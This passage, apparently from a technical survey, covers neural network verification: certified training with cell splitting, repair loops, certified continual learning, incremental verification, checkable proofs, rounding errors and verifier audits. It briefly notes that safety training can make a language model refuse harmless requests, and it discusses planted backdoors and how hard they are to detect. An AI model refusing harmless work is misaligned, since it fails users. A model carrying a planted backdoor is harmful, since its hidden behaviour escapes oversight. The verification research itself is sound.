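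Repeating this for all reachable cells gives a finite graph. A model checker can then decide whether every path through the graph reaches the hilltop, or whether every path stays within safe limits. If a property fails, the program splits the cells where it fails and resumes training. As in Clarke and colleagues' method, a property proved on the graph also holds for the real system, but counterexamples can be spurious. The program splits cells without checking whether a counterexample is spurious.

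Halving a cell along all n state variables would produce 2ⁿ new cells, so Jin and colleagues split only along the variables that the property mentions, which for the hilltop property is position alone. This produces fewer cells but can prevent a proof. In the example above, the cell is one of its own successors, so the model checker cannot rule out that the car stays there forever. Splitting the position range doesn't help, because with pushes of this size, one step changes the velocity by only a few thousandths. The next velocities still overlap the range from 0 to 0.02, and the next positions still overlap the old ones. The false alarm disappears only when the cell is narrower in velocity as well. The cells in their experiments were presumably narrow enough from the start.

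The evaluation covered 16 combinations of task, network and property across six control tasks, and all 16 were verified. For conventionally trained controllers, a different verifier, Verisig 2.0, proved only 8 of the 16. Verisig could not handle the property at all in six of the other eight cases, so the comparison makes conventional training look worse than it was. Simulations of the conventional controllers found real violations in three cases. Both kinds of controller earned about the same rewards.

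Verification time hardly depended on the size of the network. On a task with a cart on a spring, doubling the width of the hidden layers raised the time from 1,132 to 1,242 seconds, while Verisig's time on the conventional controllers rose from 1,271 to 6,829 seconds. The number of cells affects verification time much more, and Jin and colleagues say their simple interval cells are adequate only for systems with few state variables.

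### Certified training for stable controllers

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, apply the idea to controllers with stability proofs. They train a controller and a Lyapunov function together. Apart from a small margin, the loss is

> the average over all cells of max(0, B) + λ · max(0, A), plus R.

B is the verifier's upper bound on how badly any state in the cell violates the stability condition. A is the worst violation that a gradient attack finds in the cell, and λ sets its weight. The A term removes most real counterexamples early in training, and also helps in cells where the bounds are still too loose for a proof. R penalises certified regions that are too small, as in Shakhesi and colleagues' loss.

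After each pass through the cells, the program halves every cell whose bound still fails. It tries a cut along each state variable and keeps the cut that gives the two halves the lowest total loss. Training may end with a few per cent of the cells unproved, and the verifier α,β-CROWN then splits those cells further.

The table shows how the number of cells grew in some of their experiments.

| System | State variables | Cells at start | Cells after training | Cells proved by then | Pieces in final verification |
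|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 58,080 | 68,686 | 99.9993% | 12 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 58,080 | 2.3 million | 99.91% | 14,196 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 12,480 | 3.8 million | 99.95% | 17,940 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 46,336 | 29 million | 95.6% | 154 million |
| Quadrotor with estimated state | 8 | 44,032 | 20 million | 94.0% | 2.7 billion |

The verifier completed the proof for all of these systems. On the six-variable quadrotor, final verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for a controller from the best earlier counterexample-based method, and the certified region was 16 times as large. On the eight-variable version, where the controller must estimate the state from measurements, verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the region was 164 times as large.

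These figures are from the current version. The fivefold speedup reported in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* may come from an earlier set of experiments.

Part of the speedup comes from reusing the training cells. Without them, α,β-CROWN took 144 seconds for the six-variable quadrotor and did not finish the eight-variable one in 12 hours. Training took 1.5 hours for the six-variable system and 2 hours for the eight-variable one, often longer than with the earlier method. On the eight-variable system, training and verification took 2.8 hours in total, while verification alone took 8.9 hours for the earlier controller.

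In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The certified region fills only about a thousandth of the box of states under study. This is partly due to geometry, since even the largest ball inside an eight-dimensional cube fills less than 2% of it.

Shi and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that training on bounds makes networks easier to verify. They used the same verifier and network architectures as the earlier method, and their controllers took less time to verify even though the certified regions were larger. However, all the systems have at most eight state variables. Wei and colleagues found the opposite result for a database index, so the advantage may not hold for every task.

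### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Tighter bounds helped training in ART's comparison of results with and without splitting, which is the closest thing to a direct test of their effect. But tightening the bounds also changes the loss in other ways, some of which can make training harder.

Splitting the input region can change the balance between satisfying the property and accuracy. In the radar example, splitting the region into four cells gives gaps of 3.125, 5.375, 6.875 and 9.125, all smaller than the original 11.875. But ART adds the cells' losses, so the total rises from 11.875 to 24.5. The accuracy loss keeps its old weight, so each split reduces its relative influence on training. Shi and colleagues use an average, which does not grow this way but gives a region with many small cells more influence than an equally large region with few. Weighting each cell by its volume would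 avoid both effects. Lin and colleagues note that positive weights of this kind do not affect their correctness theorem.

Tight bounds can also change abruptly when the weights change. Take the function

> g(x) = ReLU(x + b) − 0.75x

for x between −1 and 1, which must not be negative. For b between −1 and 1, its true minimum is 0.75b, so raising b to 0 is enough to repair it. To get a linear lower bound, the program has to choose a line below the ReLU. A common rule picks the flat line at zero if more than half of the ReLU's input range is negative, and the line with slope 1 otherwise.

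Under this rule, the lower bound is −0.75 for every b below 0 and jumps to −0.25 when b reaches 0. Interval arithmetic gives −0.75 for all b between −1 and 1, so the linear bound is never worse. But at b = −0.1, the linear bound has zero gradient, even though a small increase in b would improve it. If the accuracy loss later pushes b from just above 0 to just below it, the loss jumps, and the bound provides no gradient to push b back up. A line with slope 0.75 gives the exact minimum, 0.75b, and a useful gradient at every b. Training therefore depends on how the bound responds to the weights as well as how tight it is.

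Tighter bounds also take longer to compute. Linear bounds require a range for the input of every ReLU, and the simple method that gives the tightest ranges runs a separate linear-bound computation for each layer. Interval arithmetic computes all the ranges in one forward pass. Tighter bounds therefore allow fewer training steps in the same computing time.

### How many cells, and whether splitting ends

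A uniform grid with ten pieces per input has 100 cells for two inputs, 100,000 for five and 100 million for eight. For a digit image of 784 pixels, it would have 10⁷⁸⁴. Splitting only the difficult cells greatly reduces their number, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The 2.7 billion cells in the last row of the table are about as many as a uniform grid with 15 pieces per variable would have. Dimension isn't the only factor, since the two pendulums have the same state variables but the one with the weaker motor ended up with 33 times as many cells.

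Certified training for image classifiers avoids the problem by covering only a small neighbourhood of each training image, so its guarantees are local. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the network's internal units instead of its inputs, but leave this to future work.

With fixed weights, splitting ends if the network satisfies the property everywhere with some margin t and the error of the bounds is at most C times the width of the cell. Every cell narrower than t/C then passes. If each of the d inputs has a range of 1 and the program repeatedly halves the cells in every direction, it needs at most about (2C/t)^d cells. This limit grows exponentially with the number of inputs, like the packing bounds in the section on stopping conditions.

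Without a margin, splitting can go on forever even when the property holds. Suppose ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) must stay at or below 0 for x between 0 and 1. The function is always exactly 0, but on a cell from a to b, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of b − a, which stays above 0 however small the cell is. (Linear bounds prove this property at once, because the two terms cancel.)

Splitting also never ends if the network violates the property, because the half containing the counterexample fails after every split. Only a change in the weights can help, and gradient training may not find one, as when ART got stuck at 481 of 500 properties. Leino and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that ART's loss will reach zero.

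Training on a partitioned domain has the same difficulty as the ordinary retraining loop, because each weight update changes the bounds on every cell, including those that have already passed. Shi and colleagues point out that such cells may need splitting again. Guaranteeing that the whole process stops would require assumptions like those behind the packing bounds, namely a single C that holds for every network training can produce, and training steps that eventually reach the margin everywhere. None of these methods has such a guarantee. In practice, Shi and colleagues stop training at some point, leave the remaining cells to the verifier, and suggest resuming training if verification fails.

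## Experiments on properties that break again

All of a network's properties depend on the same weights, so retraining that fixes one property can break another that already held. Similarly, safety training can make a language model refuse harmless requests.

A linear model that must satisfy two properties shows how retraining can repeatedly undo earlier repairs. The model is f(x) = ax + b, starting with a = 1 and b = 0. Its output must be at least 0 for x between −1 and 0, and at most 1 for x between 0 and 1. In this example, retraining uses only the newest counterexample and changes only b, by as little as possible.

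1. At the start f(x) = x, which violates the first property. The worst input is x = −1, where the output is −1. Retraining raises b to 1.
2. Now f(x) = x + 1. The first property holds, but the output at x = 1 is 2, which violates the second. Retraining lowers b to 0.
3. The model is back where it started, and b alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Keeping both counterexamples ends the cycle. With a = 1, the input −1 requires b ≥ 1 and the input 1 requires b ≤ 0, so no b satisfies both. If retraining may also change a, the constraints become b ≥ a and a + b ≤ 1, and the closest solution to the starting weights is a = b = 0.5. The output then rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, and both properties hold.

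A pool of recorded counterexamples does not prevent every regression, because each counterexample protects only a single point. Suppose the same model starts with a = 0 and b = −0.5 and must be non-negative between −1 and 0. The verifier returns x = 0, retraining raises b to 0, and the property holds everywhere. A second property then requires an output of at least 1 at x = 1, and retraining raises a to 1. The output at the recorded input is still 0, but at x = −1 it is now −1, which violates the first property. A margin would protect a small ball around the recorded input, but usually not the whole region.

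### Certified continual learning

*Continual learning* means training an existing network on new data or a new task, usually without most of the old data. It often causes *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp loss of what the network could do before. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, try to preserve a network's proven properties through such retraining. ("Regression" in their title means the breaking of something that worked.)

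Their method starts from a verified network with a certificate for each property. The certificate gives a lower and an upper bound for every unit, valid for all the inputs that the property allows. Retraining then works as follows:

1. Copy the old network, and add units if the new task needs them. New units receive values from old ones but do not feed into them.
2. Draw a few random inputs from each old property's allowed set, label them with the old network's answers, and add them to the new data. The labels are always permitted, because the old network satisfies the property.
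3. Train with an extra penalty, the regulariser. When a training input lies in an old property's allowed set, each unit outside its certified interval adds the squared distance to the middle of that interval. If there are new units, a second penalty discourages changes to the old weights.
4. After each pass through the data, check whether the certificates still hold. If one does not, verify the property again. If that fails too, *clip* the network by changing biases until the certificate holds.

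To see when clipping works, suppose the weighted sum entering a unit ranges from m to M, and the unit's certified interval runs from l to u. The bias b must then satisfy

> l − m ≤ b ≤ u − M,

and the method picks the midpoint. Such a b exists only if the sum's range is no wider than the certified interval.

This condition failed for one aircraft network, which must not advise "clear of conflict" in a certain region. After retraining, the sum behind that advisory's score varied by 6.1, but its certified interval, from −3.35 to 1.75, was only 5.1 wide. The property doesn't need bounds this tight. Pham and Sun's networks output the advisory with the highest score, so it is enough for "weak right" to outscore "clear of conflict". The score for "weak right" can therefore go above its certified upper bound, and the score for "clear of conflict" can go below its certified lower bound. A solver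 identified these two bounds, and after the method relaxed them, suitable biases existed. The repair reduced the network's accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. Relaxing the bounds further made accuracy fall quickly.

Pham and Sun tested the method on 42 ACAS Xu networks with one safety property each, and on a digit classifier and a CIFAR10 classifier with 25 robustness properties each. They also tested it on an income predictor with ten fairness properties, which require the same prediction regardless of a person's gender. The image classifiers first learned five classes and then the other five. For the other networks, the new data were more similar to the old data. The table shows how many properties held after retraining, followed by the accuracy.

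| Method | Aircraft (42 properties) | Digits (25) | CIFAR10 (25) | Income (10) | Share of all properties kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 37; 89.3% | 0; 46.9% | 0; 37.0% | 10; 81.9% | 46% |
| With samples from old properties | 41; 89.5% | 25; 75.3% | 25; 29.6% | 10; 83.5% | 99% |
| With 20% of old data | 42; 90.8% | 23; 93.0% | 4; 46.8% | 10; 84.1% | 77% |
| Full method | 42; 89.4% | 25; 74.7% | 25; 33.0% | 10; 82.6% | 100% |
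| Full method with 20% of old data | 42; 90.7% | 25; 93.2% | 25; 39.8% | 10; 84.1% | 100% |

The full method kept every property and added little training time. Training took 84 seconds instead of 77 on the aircraft networks, 73 instead of 72 on the digits, and about 8 minutes instead of 7.4 on CIFAR10. Pham and Sun say that verification, not training, limits the size of network the method can handle.

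The sampled inputs alone preserved 101 of the 102 properties. Adding the regulariser and clipping saved only one more, and clipping was necessary for only one network. The samples also protected CIFAR10 properties far better than old training data did, because old images almost never fall inside the properties' small input regions. These regions allow each pixel to change by at most 0.001, or 0.01 for the digits, so ten points probably represent them well. Sampling may work less well for properties that cover large regions.

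Old certificates do not bound the scores of classes added later. In one of Pham and Sun's examples, a network that classifies only the digits 0 and 1 has a certificate for an image of a 1, which guarantees that the score for "1" is at least 2.58 and the score for "0" is at most −3.45. After the network learns the digit 2, that class could score 5 without violating either bound, and the network would misclassify the image. The verifier therefore has to check the property again with the new classes included.

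#### Four retrainings in a row

Pham and Sun also trained classifiers on two classes, verified 25 properties, and then retrained four times, adding two classes each time.

| Classifier and method | Properties kept after retraining 1, 2, 3, 4 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary retraining | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 19.5% |
| Digits, 20% of old data | 22, 24, 24, 25 | 90.1% |
| Digits, full method | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 34.2% |
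| Digits, full method with 20% of old data | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 89.5% |
| CIFAR10, ordinary retraining | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 17.4% |
| CIFAR10, 20% of old data | 18, 15, 17, 8 | 45.8% |
| CIFAR10, full method | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 18.2% |
| CIFAR10, full method with 20% of old data | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 33.8% |

When old data were the only protection, properties broke and sometimes recovered in a later round. There may be more regressions than the totals show, since one property can break while another recovers. On CIFAR10, keeping all 25 properties lowered accuracy by 12 points when old data were available.

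The digit classifier trained with the full method recognised 64% of 0s and 78% of 1s, the two digits with certificates, and over 95% of the 8s and 9s it had just learned. It had forgotten the digits from 2 to 7, which had no certificates, and recognised none of them. Similarly, a repair loop needs ordinary training data because protecting the specification does not protect the rest of the task.

### Counting the inputs that retraining breaks

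In software engineering, a regression is usually a single case that worked before an update and fails after it. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) measures such regressions in image classifiers. It reports a *repair rate*, the share of misclassified test images that an update corrects, and a *break rate*, the share of correctly classified test images that the classifier gets wrong after the update.

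Overall accuracy can hide how many correct predictions retraining breaks. In one experiment, a CIFAR10 network classified about 7,460 test images correctly and 2,540 incorrectly. Retraining with additional data corrected about 970 of the errors but introduced about 825 new ones. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, but nearly 1,800 images had changed between right and wrong, so an engineer who had examined the old failures would have to start again.

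Their tool, NeuRecover, is designed to avoid this by changing only a few weights. It compares the network with its version from one training pass earlier to find the images that got worse and those that got better. It then selects weights that changed a lot in that pass and strongly affect the images that got worse, but not those that strongly affect the images that got better. A search tries many values for the selected weights and favors those that correct more images and break fewer. The tool uses no verifier, so it proves nothing about other inputs.

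The NeuRecover paper says that its tool breaks fewer images than retraining, but its table shows this for only six of nine networks. Retraining had the higher repair rate and the higher final accuracy on all nine, and NeuRecover lowered the accuracy of seven. NeuRecover never broke more than about 9% of the correctly classified images, whereas Arachne, an earlier tool that also adjusts selected weights, broke up to 40%.

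NeuRecover did better on narrow repairs, such as correcting cats that the network mistakes for dogs. Across six networks, it broke 0.2% to 2.0% of the images that had been classified correctly, compared with 2.3% to 12.7% for retraining. But it corrected only 2% to 12% of the targeted errors, while retraining corrected 9% to 36%. In every case, the breakage fell by a larger factor than the number of repairs, so NeuRecover suits users for whom a new failure is much worse than an old one.

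The comparison probably overstates how much damage a repair loop would do, because Tokui and colleagues retrain from the initial state instead of continuing from the finished network. Two networks trained separately can give different results on many images even when neither training run is meant to repair anything.

Repair studies from 2025 and 2026 still seem to lack counts of properties that break from one round to the next. The closest measurement comes from Kresse and colleagues, whose two retraining loops changed nearly all of a car-following controller's behaviour in one case and about half in the other, even though the training data included safe decisions by the original controller to limit side effects. In the second loop, however, the controller's action changed by only 0.036 on average, the same as with their far more local cell patches. Most of that loop's changes must therefore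 have been small, and they did not necessarily make the controller worse.

### Keeping the weights in a safe region

Retraining cannot break a property if the weights stay in a region where the property provably holds. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute such regions by giving each weight an interval and bounding the network's behaviour over all combinations of weights in these intervals. The network can then be updated with any training method, and the program moves the weights back into the region if an update takes them outside it. If the region is a box, the program does this by clipping each weight to its interval. If there are several earlier tasks, the weights must stay where all the tasks' regions overlap.

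In the model f(x) = ax + b with its original two properties, the weights a = 0 and b = 0.5 can both move by up to 0.25 in either direction without breaking either property. At the smallest repair, where a = b = 0.5, raising a breaks both properties, and any change to b alone breaks one of them. Repairing with a margin therefore makes later updates easier.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on digits, CIFAR10, hate speech detection and adaptation to several languages. They report that it matched or beat the usual methods for reducing forgetting. The property in these experiments is average accuracy on an earlier task. Since the program estimates this average from a finite sample, the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. The guarantee also covers only the old tasks. The region may contain no weights that do well on the new task.

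*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same idea to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. An engineer marks the unsafe actions in each state of the original task, and the program computes a box of weights for which the network's preferred action is safe in every state with a marked action. Because the list of states is finite, the guarantee has no sampling error. It doesn't cover hazards that exist only in the new task, or a controller that sometimes picks actions at random.

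The experiments use two small grid worlds. Controllers trained with the usual penalties on weight changes reportedly forgot how to act safely in the original task. A penalty only discourages these changes, so a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh it.

### The cost of checking every property again

After each retraining, the earlier proofs no longer apply, even for properties that the retraining did not target. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiments, checking a property took 41 seconds on average. At that rate, checking 25 properties takes about 17 minutes per round, or almost three hours for ten rounds.

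The loop can avoid some of this work by running the network on the old counterexamples first, as Ouroboros does, and retraining as soon as it finds a failure. Only the last round needs a proof of every property. But the verifier may prove 24 properties before finding that the 25th fails, and it has to prove all 24 again after the next retraining.

*Incremental verification* reuses work from earlier verifier calls. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) does this for verifiers that split on whether each ReLU is on or off. When the verifier shows that no counterexample exists for some combination, such as the third unit on and the seventh off, it records the combination as a *conflict*. A later search over part of the same input region can skip every case that contains this combination. A separate logic solver stores the conflicts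 and works out what they imply for the remaining units.

They tested this on queries from a retraining loop that learned a Lyapunov function for a docking spacecraft. If the verifier could not settle a query within five seconds, it split the input region in half and passed the conflicts on to both halves. Of the 680 queries, 491 needed such splitting. With conflict reuse, the verifier solved all 491 instead of 489, and their average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speedup. The other 189 queries took at most five seconds each, so including them would hardly change the result. The speedup was 1.35-fold on a different task, which was to find how much an image can change before a digit classifier's answer changes.

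The inherited conflicts ruled out a case or fixed a unit only 1.7 times per spacecraft query on average. Either each of these steps saved a lot of searching, or part of the speedup came from something else. For instance, the implementation doesn't re-encode the network for every query, which would save time even without inherited conflicts.

These speedups apply only within one round of the loop, because conflicts are proven to remain valid only while the network stays the same. Suppose a network contains the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 0.1). If the first is on, the second must be on too, so the verifier can record "first on, second off" as a conflict. If retraining changes 0.1 to −0.1, the input x = 0.05 turns the first unit on and the second off. A verifier that still used the old conflict would skip this input and could miss a counterexample there.

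Other methods can reuse work after the weights change, as long as they recheck whatever the change may have affected. The verifier in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the old proof's splits and computes new bounds for each final piece. This remains sound because the pieces still cover every case. If a proof splits one piece in two at each step and ends with 1,000 pieces, it also has 999 intermediate pieces, so starting from the final ones saves at most about half the bound computations. The method can save more by using the old proof to identify which splits were useful.

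*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a similar method that also uses old counterexamples. If the old network had a counterexample, the search starts with that counterexample's pattern of on and off units, because the new network is likely to have one there too. If it finds none, the method tries to adapt the old proofs for the remaining patterns. The time saved depends on how much the weights have changed. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), incremental methods for changed networks generally assume the same architecture and similar weights, so they do not directly cover retraining that adds units.

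Pham and Sun's certificates allow a faster check, in which the program tests whether each layer's bounds still follow from those of the layer before. But this test can fail even on an unchanged network if the verifier used relationships between units to get its bounds, as linear bounds do for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) in the previous section. The program then has to run the full verification.

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) uses interval neural networks to avoid rechecking a property after small updates. The verifier gives every weight an interval and proves the property for all networks within those intervals. The proof remains valid as long as retraining keeps the weights inside them. Wider intervals allow more retraining but loosen the bounds, which can make the proof fail.

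## What a passed verification proves

When the loop stops, what the user can claim about the network depends on how the last search ended:

| How the last search ended | What the user can claim |
|---|---|
| A complete verifier proved the property | Every allowed input gets a permitted output |
| An incomplete verifier proved the property | Every allowed input gets a permitted output |
| The verifier ran out of time or answered "unknown" | Nothing about the property as a whole |
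| An attack found no counterexample | The inputs that the attack tried get permitted outputs |

A proof from an incomplete verifier is as conclusive as one from a complete verifier, because both are sound. If a verifier splits the input domain into cells and runs out of time, it may have proved the property on some cells, but any of the other cells may still contain a counterexample.

Verifiers can time out even on networks trained to be verifiable. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers produced by certified training, with 10,000 robustness properties each. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 properties undecided after 1,000 seconds per property. The undecided share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

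### What the proof covers

A proof applies to the exact weights that the verifier examined, regardless of how training produced them. A network that passes after forty rounds of repair has no stronger proof than one that passes straight after ordinary training, and a network whose forty rounds end in a timeout has no proof.

After any change to the weights, even an accidental one such as a bit flipped in memory by radiation, the proof no longer applies until a verifier or a check of a stored certificate confirms the property again. Wurm shows that allowing for such faults makes verification much harder. Verifying a network with identity activations is easy when the weights are fixed, but if each weight may vary within a small interval, it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution.

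The set of allowed inputs can be very small. One of the ACAS Xu properties that Pham and Sun use restricts the five scaled inputs to ranges 0.0049, 0.019, 0.0066, 0.2 and 0.2 wide. If the full range of each scaled input is about 1 wide, the property covers roughly one forty-millionth of the input space. The proof does not cover the network's advice for inputs outside those ranges.

The verifier also proves the property as the user encoded it, which may differ from the one the user had in mind. In an example from *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the program has to show that a Lyapunov function V falls by at least a tenth in every step. V cannot fall at the equilibrium, where it is already zero, so the code allows a tolerance of 0.000001. A pass therefore proves that

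> V(next state) < 0.9 · V(current state) + 0.000001.

This forces V down towards 0.00001 but no further, provided the system stays in the verified domain. The proof shows that the system gets close to the equilibrium, not that it reaches it. (It also assumes that the equations describe the real system.)

Even many proofs that a network is robust around particular inputs may not establish a broader property, such as the absence of a backdoor. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone plants through the training data and sets off later with a trigger pattern in the input. Wurm shows that, for triggers built from a finite set of values, detecting a backdoor is harder than proving robustness around given inputs, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. A user therefore can't expect to rule out backdoors in general with a manageable number of robustness proofs.

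### Proofs that a small program can check

A user can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, but when a verifier reports that none exists, the user normally has to trust the entire verifier. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a verifier that also produces a proof, which a much simpler program can check.

The proof consists of contradictions between linear inequalities. Suppose the output 3 − 2x must stay above 0 for every x up to 1. A counterexample would have to satisfy both

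> x ≤ 1 and −2x ≤ −3,

where the second inequality says that the output is at most 0. Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding the second gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no counterexample exists. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the entire certificate. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists the three things that a checker has to test: no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel, and the right-hand sides add up to a negative number. A classical theorem, Farkas' lemma, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of such inequalities has no solution.

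A ReLU is not linear, but it becomes linear once the verifier assumes that it is on or off. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases, and the proof becomes a tree with one contradiction at the end of each branch. In an example by Isac and colleagues, a network subtracts its second input from its first, applies a ReLU, multiplies the result by −2 and applies another ReLU. The first input lies between 2 and 3 and the second between −1 and 1. The output must never fall between 0.25 and 0.5. The tree has three leaves:

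1. If the first ReLU is off, the difference between the inputs is at most 0. But it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
2. If the first ReLU is on and the second is off, the output is 0, which is outside the forbidden range.
3. If both are on, the second ReLU receives at least 0. But it receives −2 times a number that is at least 1, so at most −2.

The checker confirms that the branches cover every case and that the multipliers at each leaf produce a contradiction. It does not search, and its arithmetic needs no division, which makes rounding problems less likely.

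Verifiers also use nonlinear shortcuts. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is at most 5 too. The proof records such a step as a lemma, and the checker accepts the lemma only if it follows a rule on a list agreed in advance.

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, an existing verifier, and ran it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou reported no counterexample for 113 of the 180 combinations. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which the checker rejected 77 across 16 proofs. Isac and colleagues then ran cvc5, a general logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, on those 77 cases. It confirmed in under 20 seconds per case that none contained a counterexample. Marabou's conclusions were therefore correct, but rounding had probably made parts of its proofs invalid.

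Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. Isac and colleagues report that checking was shorter than solving "by a factor of 66.5%", which presumably means it took about a third of the time. The overhead may be larger in ordinary use, because they switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs. Marabou also simplifies each problem before the proof begins, so checking the proof would not reveal an error in that step.

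A proof can be far longer than a counterexample because the number of leaves in the proof can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. A method that always gave short proofs would settle the open problem of whether NP equals coNP. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for ways to shrink the proofs that verifiers produce.

The checker could also contain errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) uses the theorem prover Imandra to prove that the core of the checker is sound.

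### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Many verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. Take the network

> f(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic the ReLU is always on, the two large numbers cancel, and f(x) = x. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are 2 apart. The sum x + 16,777,216 therefore rounds to 16,777,216, and the program returns 0 for every x in the interval. A verifier can correctly prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.5, and the deployed network will violate the property at every one of those inputs.

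The verifier's own arithmetic can fail in the same way. If it computes its bounds in 32 bits and ignores rounding, it reports that f never exceeds 0, which is false in exact arithmetic and when the same network runs in 64 bits. A verifier can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which keeps the bounds valid but makes them slightly looser. Isac and colleagues warn that rounding could compromise a verifier's soundness, and cite a 2021 paper by Jia and Rinard on exploiting verified networks through floating-point error.

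The example was deliberately built to make rounding errors matter. In ordinary networks these errors are usually tiny, so they matter mainly when a network barely satisfies its property. Counterexample-guided retraining tends to produce such networks because the removal step stops soon after the recorded inputs pass. A larger margin also reduces this risk.

Recompiling a network can also change its outputs. A compiler might detect that the ReLU above is always on and merge the two large numbers, and the network would then return x instead of 0 with the same weights. Changing how an operation is implemented, or the order of additions, normally has a much smaller effect.

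*Quantisation* changes the weights themselves by storing them in fewer bits to save memory. Suppose the stored weight must be a multiple of 0.03. The repaired one-weight model f(x) = 1 − x then becomes f(x) = 0.99 − x, which fails for every x above 0.99. Rounding moves the weight by at most 0.015, so a margin of 0.015 would have been enough in this model. In a deep network the errors of many weights combine, so it is safer to quantise first and verify the result. A proof that holds for intervals of weights remains valid if the quantised weights stay inside them, but it does not cover rounding of the values passed between layers.

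A verifier could model the deployed arithmetic exactly, but that seems even harder. Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in finite-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete for properties stated in terms of bits. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than standard verification of ReLU networks over real numbers, which is co-NP-complete.

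Rounding has also caused trouble for the annual verification competition. In earlier editions, a counterexample could miss the stated limits by a small tolerance and still count, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed inputs and ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output missed the violation condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its answer did not count against tools that had proved the property. They acknowledge that the outcome for borderline inputs still depends on the software that runs the network.

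### Audits of verifiers

Verifiers can also give wrong answers because of ordinary programming errors. To find these, auditors need properties whose true answer they know.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. Its training method teaches each network to give wrong answers at a few chosen inputs and to be correct and robust almost everywhere else, so that attacks don't easily find the planted inputs. If a verifier reports a proof of a property that a planted counterexample violates, the verifier must contain an error. The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Several of the control results in earlier sections depend on α,β-CROWN, though the bugs found by this benchmark may not affect those proofs.

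Each network in the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark encodes a random Boolean formula, with one input per variable. A counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. Of the benchmark's 100 formulas, 50 have such an assignment.

Ladner and colleagues also count wrong answers across the competition's main track. Their count combines false proofs with reported violations for which the tool gave no valid counterexample. The table lists all 13 tools.

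| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Act | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| N2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
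| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |

Most of the 955 incorrect results from Agate, an early prototype, are probably violations that it detected without supplying usable counterexamples, rather than false proofs. Agate received no credit for any violation, and on several benchmarks its number of errors almost matches the number of violated properties. On a benchmark of text classifiers, for example, it had 661 errors, and the leading tools found 662 violations.

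Other tools' errors are harder to interpret. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on the same text benchmark and the other 8 on SoundnessBench. SuperSimple made all 14 of its errors on SAT ReLU. CORA's only error was also on SAT ReLU, where it proved all 50 properties that hold and found 49 of the 50 violations. The error must therefore have been on a property with a counterexample, but CORA may have either claimed a false proof or returned an invalid counterexample. α,β-CROWN's single error was on SoundnessBench, which α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed.

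The counts may miss false proofs that no other tool refuted with a counterexample. On SAT ReLU, however, eight tools found all 50 violations, so any false proof there would have been noticed.

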